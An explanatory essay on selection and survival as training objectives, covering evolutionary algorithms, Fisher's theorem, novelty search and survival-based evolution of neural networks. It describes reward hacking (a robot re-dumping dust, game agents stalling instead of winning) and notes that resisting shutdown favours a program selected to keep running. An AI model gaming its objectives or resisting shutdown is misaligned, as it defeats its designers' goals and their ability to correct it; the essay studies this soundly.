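# Selection pressure and survival as training objectives for AI systems

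## What it means to train a system by selection

To train a computer system by selection, designers make many variants, keep or copy some, discard the rest, and repeat. The variants can be programs, robot controllers or neural networks (networks of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output). Usually the designers choose a measure of quality in advance, and the algorithm favours the variants that score best. They can also set no measure, in which case a variant stays in the population if it keeps running and spreads if its copies multiply, much as organisms do. Eiben and Smith (2012), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, trace the idea back to 1948, when Alan Turing proposed "genetical or evolutionary search". By 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann was running experiments on computers.

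### Natural selection and the evolutionary loop

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives his 1970 and 1978 versions. In the 1978 version, individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring (differential success). In the 1970 version, the heredity condition was that fitness itself must pass from parent to offspring. Darwin illustrated the process with a pack of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more young, which also have long legs.

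Lewontin's conditions require neither a goal nor a living thing. A population of computer programs meets them if the programs differ, copies resemble their originals, and some programs leave more copies than others. Meeting the conditions does not always produce evolution, although Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that with variation, heredity and selection "you must get evolution". Some populations meet them and stay the same because selection holds several variants in balance. The philosopher Samir Okasha found a subtler exception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. Long-legged wolves may have more young on average, and their young may on average have long legs, but leg length need not increase if the wolves with the largest litters happen to be the ones whose young do not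 take after them. In Peter Godfrey-Smith's counterexample, a population changes without meeting the conditions, because one of two variants breeds twice as fast even though both have the same average number of offspring.

An evolutionary algorithm runs this process on purpose. The designers choose a data structure to stand for a candidate solution, and the algorithm then goes round a loop:

1. Generate a starting population, usually at random.
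2. Evaluate each member.
3. Select parents.
4. Copy the parents with changes, by mutation (small random alterations) or recombination (mixing two parents).
5. Evaluate the offspring, select who goes through to the next round, and return to step 3.

The loop ends when a solution is good enough or the computing time runs out. In a toy example from Eiben and Smith, the task is to find the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The algorithm stores 18 as the binary string 10010 and scores it by squaring it, which gives 324. If a mutation flips the second digit, the string becomes 11010, or 26, and the score rises to 676. Engineers used the same loop to design an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. The antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

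The loop selects at two points. Parent selection determines which individuals have offspring, and survivor selection determines which ones stay. Parent selection is usually a weighted lottery in which even weak candidates have a small chance, since a search that follows only the current best can get stuck on a mediocre solution. Survivor selection is often deterministic; for example, parents and offspring are ranked together and only the top of the list is kept. The two can also follow different criteria. In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014), which uses a swarm of simulated robots, the environment determines which variants survive and a user's task determines which ones breed. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) notes that the exchange of genetic material between robots in this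 setting adds mating as a further point of selection. "Survival" is therefore ambiguous as a training objective, since it can mean that a program keeps running or that it leaves copies, and a program can do one without the other.

### Fitness before and after the fact

Biologists and programmers use the word "fitness" for different things. In biology it means success at surviving and reproducing, which an observer measures afterward, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* treats the exact meaning as a serious conceptual problem. In evolutionary computing it is a score that the algorithm computes before reproduction and uses to decide which candidates reproduce.

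Explicit fitness, then, is a score that the designer writes down and the algorithm computes for each variant. Implicit fitness is success that nobody computes and that shows only afterwards, in which variants persisted or spread. With implicit fitness, as Haasdijk and colleagues put it, the number of offspring determines whether a genome was successful, where in an ordinary algorithm the success comes first and the offspring follow from it. They add that evolution of this kind adapts a population to its environment and will not address any task a user has in mind. (Roboticists also use these two words in another sense. For Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics*, a fitness function is more explicit the more constraints it places on how the robot should solve its task, so an "implicit" function in that sense can still be a formula.)

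How many offspring a variant has depends on the selection method as well as its score. Under proportionate selection, a variant's expected share of the next generation is its score divided by the sum of all scores. Lichocki, Keller and Floreano showed that the score a programmer assigns matches what biologists call fitness only under this method. They ran populations of 500 two-agent teams for 1,000 generations. Each agent began with one point and could keep it or give it to its partner. A team has two points in total whether both agents keep theirs or one gives its point to the other, so proportionate selection gives the team the same expected number of offspring in both cases. Truncation selection keeps only the top-scoring fraction of agents. If the cutoff is high, an agent with two points may survive where two agents with one point each would both be eliminated. The researchers tried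 100 settings of the fraction kept, with 30 runs of each, and the amount of cooperation that evolved depended on the setting.

So the selection rule has to mean the whole procedure, as carried out, that decides which variants stay or spread, and the score is one part of it. Selection pressure is the degree to which a trait changes a variant's chance of staying or spreading, and a designer can alter it without changing the score, by moving the cut-off. *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selective pressures in evolutionary robotics, separates "goal refiners", which change the definition of a good solution, from "process helpers", which only help the search. The experiment with the teams suggests that the selection method can change what evolves as well as how quickly.

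### Four programs and no scores

Selection methods differ in how much information they need. Roulette-wheel selection, also called proportionate selection, needs a numerical score for every candidate. Rank-based selection needs only an order from best to worst. Tournament selection needs even less, because it compares a few candidates at a time and selects the best of them.

Suppose four programs, A, B, C and D, play a board game that cannot end in a draw, and the same program wins every time a given pair plays. The selection rule pairs the four at random, has each pair play, and replaces each loser with a copy of the winner. It repeats this until all four programs are the same. When a program plays its own copy, nothing changes.

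Suppose four programs play a game in pairs, and a copy of each winner replaces the loser. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and D loses to everyone. If the first draw pairs A with B and C with D, the population becomes A, A, C, C. Once the As are paired with the Cs, C wins both games and all four programs are copies of C. A computer could carry out every step, and the procedure has a definite result even though nobody wrote a formula for good play or gave any program a score.

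The result depends on the draw, however. If B first meets C while A meets D, then A and B meet in the second round and A takes over. If A first meets C while B meets D, B wins. Scores that predict every game can't be assigned afterwards either, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The same rule would be just as easy to run if A beat everyone, B beat C and D, and C beat D, but then such scores would exist and the rule would always end with four copies of A.

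This example omits mutation, so it can only pick among programs that already exist. It would be an evolutionary process if the rule changed each copy slightly and new players kept entering the contest.

### Reinforcement learning and gradients

Designers train most current AI systems by methods other than selection. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action using a policy (a rule, usually a neural network) and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent accumulates as much reward as possible. In one standard method, SARSA, the agent keeps an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the future reward it can expect from action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it computes an error, *r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*, where *r* is the reward it has just received, *s′* and *a′* are the next situation and action, and *γ* is a discount, normally between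 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. It then moves its old estimate slightly in the direction of the error. As in selection, the agent tries different actions, and those that lead to more reward become more common. But the competition is between actions within one agent rather than between whole agents, and learning cannot begin until someone has decided how to reward each step. Death removes a variant from a population without any need for a reward, whereas a single agent can learn from its own death only if the designers assign it a reward or penalty and restart the agent.

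Gradient-based training, the usual way to set the weights of a neural network, starts from an objective function, a formula that gives every candidate a score to raise or lower. For a neural network the score is often a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. The algorithm calculates how to change every weight to reduce the loss, then takes a small step in that direction: *θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)*, where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, *∇L* for its slope and *η* for the size of the step. Repeated many times, this resembles evolution in that small changes accumulate into a system nobody designed by hand. But mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection acts on the results, whereas a gradient indicates a useful change before the algorithm makes it. Calculating a gradient requires a formula with a usable slope. When designers can only try a candidate and see what happens,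 an algorithm can at best estimate the gradient from samples, as Eiben and Smith point out. Selection requires only the outcomes. The methods can also be combined. Many reinforcement learning systems use gradients to adjust their policies, and developers can train several networks by gradient and then keep one.

### What the designers want and what they get

The selection rule is distinct from the intended goal, which is what the designers want the trained system to do. The learned goal is what the system actually pursues, as far as its behaviour shows. In an experiment that combined evolution with reinforcement learning, the three clearly differed.

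In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben put 500 simulated agents into a grid world with 8,000 edible and 10,000 poisonous plants. Evolution had no objective function to maximise. Agents died when they ran out of energy or reached a maximum age. Two agents had a child if both agreed to mate, which used a third of each parent's energy. The aim was a population that sustained itself and learned to avoid the poisonous plants. With evolution alone, the population lasted only about 1,000 time steps. When each agent also learned during its life by SARSA, with the energy gained from an action as the reward, the population lasted longer. But the agents became less willing to mate, and the population had almost disappeared after 15,000 steps. Adding a fixed positive reward for mating, the "pleasure" of the title, solved this problem.

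Energy was a proxy in this experiment, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. It was a sensible choice because an agent without energy dies, but it left out births, which a population also needs. Proxies are hard to avoid even in ordinary evolutionary computing, where Eiben and Smith describe the fitness function as a "heuristic estimation" of a solution's quality.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the selection rule in a way that defeats the intended goal. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up could earn points indefinitely by emptying its bag on the floor and picking up the same dust again. An agent can do this without understanding its designers' purpose, although the term suggests cunning. For example, agents that stop mating because mating uses energy have also followed their reward to a result their designers did not want.

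### Three senses of "well-defined"

Whether survival is a well-defined objective may depend on whether the selection rule can be applied without further judgement. "Delete every program that crashes" can be, once "crash" has a technical meaning, but "keep the most promising programs" requires somebody to decide each time what is promising. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) classifies livestock breeding as artificial selection with natural reproduction, and breeders may or may not follow a fixed rule. A farmer who breeds from the cows with the highest milk yield does, while one who breeds from the finest animals may change the standard from year to year without noticing.

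In a more demanding sense, training by selection means that the process raises some fixed quantity, a maximand. This quantity has to stay the same from round to round while the population changes. Otherwise, because every round has winners, it is easy to call whatever they have "fitness" and conclude that fitness went up. Eiben and Smith call it easy, "although somewhat misleading", to see evolution as optimising a fitness function. In the alternative they describe, fitness expresses the requirements of an environment, and a population comes to match those requirements more closely.

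Designers want to know whether raising the quantity they select for achieves their goal. Haasdijk and colleagues distinguish viability, a system's ability to keep operating in its environment, from usefulness, its ability to do the job its users set. For example, a program that refuses every request may be very hard to crash, but it is not useful.

A process can count as training in one sense but not in another. The game-playing programs had a rule that anyone could run, but it had no score to raise because A, B and C beat each other in a circle. The toy algorithm with the binary strings has both a rule and a fixed quantity, but it would not help somebody who wanted a small number. The same three questions apply to every case that follows, from genes and digital organisms to language models and the market in which companies sell them.

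## Whether natural selection maximises anything

In nature, variants spread or die out without anyone setting a goal. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how variants change in number, gives exact results about what this process increases. Biologists have argued for nearly a century about whether it increases fitness, as the phrase "survival of the fittest" suggests, and part of the argument is about what fitness means.

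### The charge of tautology

If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that survive, then "the fittest survive" means only that the survivors survive, which would be true of any population and explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the success of Darwin's explanation of adaptation without a designer depends on what "fitness" means.

In *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, the philosophers Mills and Beatty (1979) replied that fitness is a propensity to leave a certain number of offspring, not the number an organism happens to leave. A fair coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads even if it lands tails five times in a row. Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins in childhood, and the other grows up to have three children. If fitness were the number of offspring, the surviving twin would have been fitter. On the propensity view,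 the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. Fitness can then help explain who left more offspring, because an organism has it before it reproduces.

Some critics think this only moves the problem, since "whatever is likelier to leave offspring will probably leave more" still sounds like a definition. They have a point about that sentence, but claims about particular traits can turn out false, such as the claim that longer legs make a wolf likelier to raise young. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) avoids the circularity differently, by treating each type of organism as a hypothesis about its environment. A type becomes more common when its hypothesis made the actual environment probable, just as a theory becomes more probable when it predicted the evidence. Fitness is then a statistical model of a specific environment.

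### The replicator equation and Fisher's theorem

Suppose that several types of thing copy themselves, and that the population of type *i* grows at a rate equal to its size times its fitness *fᵢ*. Let *pᵢ* be the type's share of the whole population, and let *f̄* be the mean fitness, which is the sum of every share times its fitness. The mathematician John Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives how the shares change:

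*dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)*

In the replicator equation, a type's share grows when its fitness is above the mean and shrinks when it is below. If every type's fitness rose by the same amount, the shares would change exactly as before, because only differences in fitness matter.

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. On its usual reading, the mean fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness (the average squared distance from the mean). A variance cannot be negative, so it seems mean fitness cannot fall.

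If a population is split equally between a type that leaves one copy per generation and a type that leaves two, its mean fitness is 1.5. After one generation the shares are one third and two thirds, and the mean is 1.667. The gain of 0.167 equals the original variance in fitness (0.25, since each type was 0.5 from the mean) divided by the original mean. After another generation the mean is 1.8, and it keeps rising towards 2. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proves this version of the theorem, in which the gain is the variance divided by the mean, for populations that change in discrete generations. In Fisher's version, the gain is the variance itself. According to Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, Fisher's version is correct for the logarithm of the growth factor in continuous time, which is what he had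 in mind, but incorrect for the number of copies per generation.

Under these conditions natural selection does maximise mean fitness, which rises until only the fittest of the original types is left. The search for the number with the largest square meets the most important condition, because a number's score does not depend on which other numbers are in the population.

Mutation alone can keep selection from maximising mean fitness. Ahmed and colleagues simulated a population of one million for 4,000 generations, with mutation rates and effects taken from influenza. Every individual began with a fitness of 1 and had a 0.2 chance of a harmful mutation. Mean fitness fell to 0.8 and stayed around there, although selection was acting the whole time. That figure is the best fitness, 1, multiplied by the fraction of offspring that escape mutation, 0.8. Harris describes a related effect called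 "survival of the flattest", in which tolerance of copying errors matters as much as performance. A very fit type can lose to a less fit one if most mutations ruin its offspring, while the less fit type's mutants do nearly as well as their parents. Experiments on viruses have confirmed this effect.

### When fitness depends on the rest of the population

The theorem in its usual reading also requires each type's fitness to stay the same as the shares change. Baez shows what happens otherwise. The rate of change of mean fitness has two parts:

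*df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ pᵢ (dfᵢ/dt)*

Mean fitness changes for two reasons. Fitter types gain share, which raises mean fitness at a rate given by the variance in fitness. The fitness values themselves also change, which can lower mean fitness. Biologists call fitness frequency-dependent when it depends on how common the various types are.

Natural selection can greatly reduce mean fitness, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Organisms meet in random pairs, and each type either always cooperates or always defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If these payoffs are fitness and *x* is the share of cooperators, cooperators average 3*x* and defectors average 1 + 4*x*. Defectors therefore always do better, by 1 + *x*, and their share keeps growing. Mean fitness is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which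 falls from 2.99 when 99 per cent of the population cooperates to 1 as the cooperators disappear.

When half the population cooperates, the variance in fitness is 0.56, which on its own would raise mean fitness at that rate. But as defectors spread, both types meet more of them, which lowers mean fitness at a rate of 1.31. Mean fitness therefore falls at a net rate of 0.75. Defectors always have the higher fitness, so they keep spreading, and the population ends with the lowest mean fitness possible.

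*The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for evolutionary games that include chance, where the mean may fall once the game affects fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviews more than 50 years of work on frequency dependence and finds that mean fitness does not reliably rise and is rarely at a maximum when the population settles. A 1967 model showed that a population can even settle at a minimum.

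Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the better strategy, rock-paper-scissors has no type that stays best. Suppose a win adds 1 to a type's fitness and a loss subtracts 1. Every gain is matched by an equal loss, so mean fitness never changes, however large the variance is. When rock is common, paper spreads, followed by scissors and then rock again. In a very large population, the shares of the three types cycle this way forever. The board-game programs formed the same kind of cycle, but one of them could take over because there were only four.

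If a win instead adds 2 and a loss still subtracts 1, the population spirals in towards equal shares of all three types, where mean fitness is highest. *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) proves that, in games with this symmetry, a mix containing every type is globally stable if it is a resting point and a strict local peak of mean fitness. Whether mean fitness ends at a peak can therefore depend on the payoff for a win. Even when it does, the three types remain equally common, so a designer who wanted the single best player would not get one.

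Baez offers a replacement for Fisher's theorem that holds even when a type's fitness depends on how common each type is. The variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the population's make-up changes, given a suitable measure of distance between populations. A population whose members vary in fitness therefore always changes, but it doesn't necessarily improve.

### Genes, and a second reading of Fisher

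The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured mean fitness as a landscape in which selection moves populations uphill towards peaks. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) describes this picture and Fisher's theorem as mathematical versions of the layman's idea of natural selection. The picture holds in simple models of a single gene with random mating and constant fitness. But in 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any peak, even though no organism's fitness depends on how common the others are. Birch explains that this can happen because a child receives a new combination of its parents' genes, and a gene that helped a parent can do harm in combination with different genes.

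Fisher knew that mean fitness could fall, and in 1941 he published an example himself. In 1972 George Price proposed a reading on which the theorem was exactly true after all, because it concerned only part of the change. To find that part, first estimate the average effect of each allele (each variant of a gene) on fitness. Then let the allele frequencies change as they actually do, but calculate the new mean as though the average effects had stayed the same. In discrete generations this partial change is

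*Δ_F W̄ = σ_A² / W̄*

where *W̄* is the mean fitness and *σ_A²* is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that the alleles' average effects account for. The partial change is never negative.

Fisher attributed the rest of the change in mean fitness to a deteriorating environment, which included improving competitors. He thought that a population's growth rate must stay close to zero over time. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) calls the result an approximate conservation law, in which deterioration usually cancels the gains from selection. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) reinterprets the partial change due to selection as information about the environment that the genes capture, again with the environment held constant.

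Birch accepts the mathematics but denies that the partial change is the effect of natural selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors become more common because of selection, and everybody's payoffs fall because defectors are more common. Attributing the first change to selection and the second to a worsening environment is only an accounting choice. In cases like this, selection cannot act without changing the environment, even if one could say that it would raise mean fitness in a constant one. Birch's objection seems right for a designer, or anyone else who wants to know how a process will turn out, because the outcome depends on the total change.

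### Growth over many generations

Even if each type's fitness did not depend on the other types, "survival" would not specify how long a type has to survive or how to average its growth over good and bad generations. Suppose type A multiplies by 1.1 every generation. Type B multiplies by 2 or by 0.5 with equal chance, and all its copies get the same factor in a given generation, as plants in one valley share the weather. B's expected growth factor is the arithmetic average of 2 and 0.5, which is 1.25, so B is fitter than A by this measure.

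But growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A good generation followed by a bad one returns B to its original size, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. Long-run growth therefore depends on the geometric mean, which is 1.0 for B (the square root of 2 × 0.5) and 1.1 for A. After 20 generations A is 6.7 times its original size, while B, with ten good generations and ten bad ones, has not grown. The chance that B is ahead of A falls from a half after one generation to about a quarter after 20 and about a tenth after 100.

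B's expected size is still larger than A's at every point. After 20 generations it is 87 times the starting size, because a few lucky runs produce very large populations and pull up the average. A rule that compares expected sizes would choose B, but a rule that picks whichever type is more common would, in the long run, almost always choose A.

This result depends on all copies of B sharing the same draw. If each copy had its own luck, good and bad draws would average out within a large population, which would then grow by a factor of about 1.25 per generation and overtake A. Both averages are therefore useful. Harris's model of AI lineages, for example, takes the arithmetic mean across descendants and the geometric mean across generations. If a shared factor of zero has any chance of occurring, the geometric mean is zero, however good the other years are.

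This is a difficulty for defining fitness as expected offspring. Ten years after their paper, Mills (by then Susan Finsen) and Beatty were criticising their own proposal, asking among other things why fitness should be measured only one generation ahead. "Propensity to survive" can be an objective only after someone has chosen a time span and a way to average.

### What has to survive

A designer who selects for survival also has to decide what should survive. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gene with two variants. Organisms with two copies of the first variant have a fitness of 1, those with one copy of each have 1.2, and those with two copies of the second have 0.01. The second variant still settles at about 14 per cent of all copies of the gene, and at that point both variants multiply by the same factor, 1.029 per generation. The second variant persists through the organisms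 that carry one copy of it, while about 2 per cent of organisms inherit two copies and leave almost no offspring.

Groups raise a similar question. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) considers an organism whose fitness *w* depends on its own trait *x* and on its group's average *y*. The effect of a small increase in the trait is

*dw/dx = ∂w/∂x + (∂w/∂y)(dy/dx)*

The first term is the direct effect on the organism. The second is the effect of a changed group, multiplied by *dy/dx*, which measures how closely the group's average trait follows the individual's. In the prisoner's dilemma, let *x* be an organism's chance of cooperating and *y* its group's average. The direct effect of cooperating more is always negative. If organisms meet at random, *dy/dx* is zero and defection spreads. If every group consists of identical members, *dy/dx* is 1, and cooperation spreads because the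 benefit from a more cooperative group outweighs the direct cost. Starting from universal defection, cooperation begins to spread when *dy/dx* exceeds 1/4. The payoffs are the same in every case, so the outcome depends only on how organisms are grouped.

A designer of AI systems has more kinds of survival to choose from. Resisting shutdown helps a program that has to keep running, while one that only has to leave copies can stop once it has made them. A set of weights survives as long as somebody keeps the file, even if nobody runs it. A behaviour can outlast every network that showed it if developers train the next network on examples the old ones produced. "Keep what survives" means something different in each case, and a system that does well under one meaning may do badly under another.

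### Organisms as maximisers

Many biologists who study animal behaviour assume that an organism acts as if it were trying to have as many offspring as possible. The biologist Alan Grafen has spent years trying to justify this assumption mathematically. Grafen (2002) sought a replacement for Fisher's theorem that would support it, and *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008) introduces the argument.

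For Grafen, rising mean fitness was always "a false trail". A biologist who asks why an eye has a certain shape compares the shapes an animal could have had and asks which would have led to the most offspring. Formally, this means finding the phenotype *φ* (the organism's features and behaviour) in a set of possible phenotypes *Φ* that gives the highest value of *f*(*φ*). Mean fitness depends instead on the gene frequencies of a whole population, which are not a trait of any animal. Models like Moran's, in which mean fitness falls, therefore do not contradict Grafen's claim. Grafen adds in *The formal darwinism project in outline* that by maximisation biologists do not mean that a quantity rises as the population changes, so the usual mathematics of such quantities cannot represent what they mean.

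Grafen proves links between gene frequencies and this kind of optimisation problem, rather than proving that mean fitness rises. He uses two conditions. There is no scope for selection if no possible heritable trait would become more or less common on average. There is no potential for selection if no available alternative phenotype would spread if introduced. Both conditions hold if and only if every organism has the best available phenotype. If organisms differ in fitness, each gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with fitness, which measures how strongly the two go together.

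Birch's main objection is that these conditions do not show where evolution stops. Sickle-cell disease follows the pattern of the gene with two variants, since one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria and two copies cause the disease. The population reaches a stable balance in which many organisms are far from the best phenotype, and a gene that protected all its carriers would spread if it appeared. A population can also meet both of Grafen's conditions and still change. If every organism carried one copy of each variant, all would have the best phenotype and both conditions would hold. But with random mating, half of the next generation would carry two copies of one variant or the other, and with the fitness values that Ahmed and colleagues used, mean fitness would drop from 1.2 to 0.85. Grafen himself drew attention to such cases and has conceded that they may call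 the value of the links into question.

The proofs also assume that there is no mutation, that all organisms face the same problem, and that fitness does not depend on frequency. Grafen later extended them to social behaviour by replacing an organism's own offspring with inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives. Frequency dependence is harder to accommodate, and Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, finds it implausible that anything close to fitness is maximised under it. One proposed repair treats the current mix of organisms as part of the environment. Organisms can then be doing the best they can in the circumstances, but the best strategy may change every generation, so selection has no fixed quantity to increase.

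The two sides are partly talking about different things. *Fitness Maximization* (Birch, 2017) separates claims about the population's mean fitness from claims about individual organisms, and claims about where evolution stops from claims about which way it is heading. This gives four kinds of maximisation, and the paper argues that none of them implies any other. For example, in a population of defectors, no member could do better by cooperating, so each is maximising its own payoff given what the rest do, but the mean payoff is as low as it can go.

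As a compromise, the biologist Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar. Genetic constraints may hold a population at several temporary stops, but new mutations eventually free it, and at the last stop no organism could do better by behaving differently. Whether a real population gets that far depends on how often useful mutations arise and how long its environment stays the same, which biologists cannot work out from mathematics alone. Birch concludes that they should look for conditional principles of maximisation instead of a universal one, then show that the conditions held for particular traits. For Darwin's wolves, that would mean finding out whether long legs were still an advantage once most of the pack had them.

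## Search that works without a stated goal

Natural selection often has no fixed quantity to increase, yet it has produced eyes and wings, which raises the question of whether a search needs a stated goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that stating the goal can even prevent a search from reaching it. They devised novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that ignores how well a candidate does at its task and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

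Lehman and Stanley argue that an objective function favours designs that already score well, while the stepping stones, the intermediate designs that lead by small changes to a good one, may score badly. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. You escape by first pushing your fingers together, but that move would lower a score based on how far apart they are. They call an objective deceptive if following it leads a search into dead ends, where every small change makes the score worse.

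### How novelty search works

Novelty search keeps the usual evolutionary loop and changes only the score:

1. Run each candidate and record a description of its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, this can be the place where it stops.
2. Measure how far this description is from those of the current population and of an archive, which stores earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Average the distances to the *k* nearest of these neighbours.
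4. Add the candidate to the archive if its average is above a set threshold.
5. Breed from the candidates with the highest averages, and repeat.

The score in step 3 is

*ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)*

where *x* is the candidate's behaviour, *μᵢ* is its *i*-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from 1 to *k*. Suppose *k* is 2 and earlier robots have stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. A robot that stops at 9 metres scores 6.5, the average of 6 and 7. But once the archive contains robots that stopped at 9 and 10 metres, another one that stops at 9 scores only 0.5.

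Lehman and Stanley combined this score with NEAT, a method that starts with small neural networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones. For example, the search may first find several ways for a two-legged robot to fall over. When no new ways to fall are left, a robot can only score well by staying on its feet for a while.

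### The deceptive maze

In the main experiment, a neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. One version of the algorithm scored each robot by a constant minus its final straight-line distance from the goal. The novelty version compared the robots' final positions with one another, and a third assigned random scores. The settings were otherwise the same. The table shows how many runs of each version produced a robot that reached the goal.

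| Score used for selection | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

(A later passage in the paper gives four successes in the hard maze, instead of three, for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal.) Even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, the goal-directed search needed about three times as many trials as the other method.

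The hard maze has dead ends that point towards the goal, while the correct route first leads away from it. A robot that drives into a dead end stops at a short straight-line distance from the goal, so it scores well and has many offspring. A robot that has started along the correct route stops further away and has few. The population therefore gathers in the dead ends, and selection removes the robots that were making progress. Under novelty search, robots in a dead end soon score badly because many others have stopped there, while those on the correct route score well because few have.

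Lehman and Stanley designed this maze to be deceptive, so it could have exaggerated novelty search's advantage. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they tested the methods on 360 randomly generated mazes, running each method ten times per maze. Novelty search again solved significantly more mazes, but all the methods did worse as the mazes became harder, and none reliably solved many whose shortest route was longer than 80 squares. A two-legged robot also walked farther with novelty search, averaging 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres when the score was the distance walked.

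Novelty search depends on how the designers describe behaviour. When the maze was missing two outer walls, a robot could always score well by wandering to a new spot in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. In another test, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal. A robot in a dead end then counted the same as one equally far away on the correct route, and success in the hard maze fell to 11 runs out of 40. But novelty search still solved the maze consistently with a coarse description that recorded only which quarter of the maze each robot stopped in.

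Novelty search may not reach a particular goal, even with a good description of behaviour. It also does not improve a solution it has found unless the improvement makes the behaviour unusual. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find an approximate solution, then tuning that solution with an ordinary objective.

### Minimal criteria

Minimal criterion methods let every candidate above a threshold reproduce, without ranking those that pass. Unlike in truncation selection, a whole population can pass or fail. The biological reasoning, given in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, is that all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria of survival and reproduction, though they live in very different ways.

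Minimal criteria novelty search combines the search for new behaviour with a threshold that candidates must pass. In a maze with missing walls, for example, designers could exclude every robot that stopped outside the maze. If the threshold is so hard that no candidate passes, the algorithm has no basis for ranking one above another.

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and robots together. A maze could reproduce if some robot solved it, and a robot could reproduce if it solved some maze. One run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them. But any maze that a robot can solve meets this criterion, whether it is easy or hard, so the criterion does not ensure that the mazes get harder or the robots become more capable.

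Survival can itself be the threshold for reproduction. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, placed small neural networks in a row of cells. At each time step, every network had a chance of putting a mutated copy of itself into an empty neighbouring cell. The researchers set a condition for death in each task. In one task, a network had to balance a pole on a moving cart and died if the pole fell too far. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the row.

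The results were odder in the video games, where the networks learned to survive without winning. In Pong, where a network died if it let the ball past, the population found a paddle position that kept the rally going forever, so neither side scored. Space Invaders ends when the player destroys the last alien, so the networks learned to shoot all the aliens but one and dodge its fire.

Schmidgall and Hays never scored their networks, and they describe their method as having no reward or objective. But selection strongly favoured long life, because a network that lives twice as long gets twice as many chances to copy itself. The researchers' definition of death also affected how the networks behaved. In a boxing game, networks that died when they fell behind on points learned to score only when necessary and let the clock run down. Networks that died after being hit once learned to stand in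 a corner and keep jabbing, which drove the computer opponent back before it could hit them.

A third kind of task required a robot arm to touch targets to gain energy. The arm spun fast in circles, sweeping every place a target could be. When the researchers made movement use energy, it went back to reaching slowly and precisely. They had adjusted the condition for survival until they got the behaviour they expected, much as other designers adjust a reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al.) finds that experiments with digital evolution often reveal that researchers asked for something very different from what they thought. That happened here even though the researchers wrote no score, because the survival condition they set already specified what they were asking for.

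### Selection by human choice

Designers can also let people choose which candidates reproduce. Picbreeder is a website where users evolve pictures that the software draws from mathematical functions. A user picks the pictures they like, the software breeds variations of them, and the user picks again. Users can publish their results for others to evolve further. The software follows an exact rule to make the variations, but each choice depends on a person's judgement, and different users want different things.

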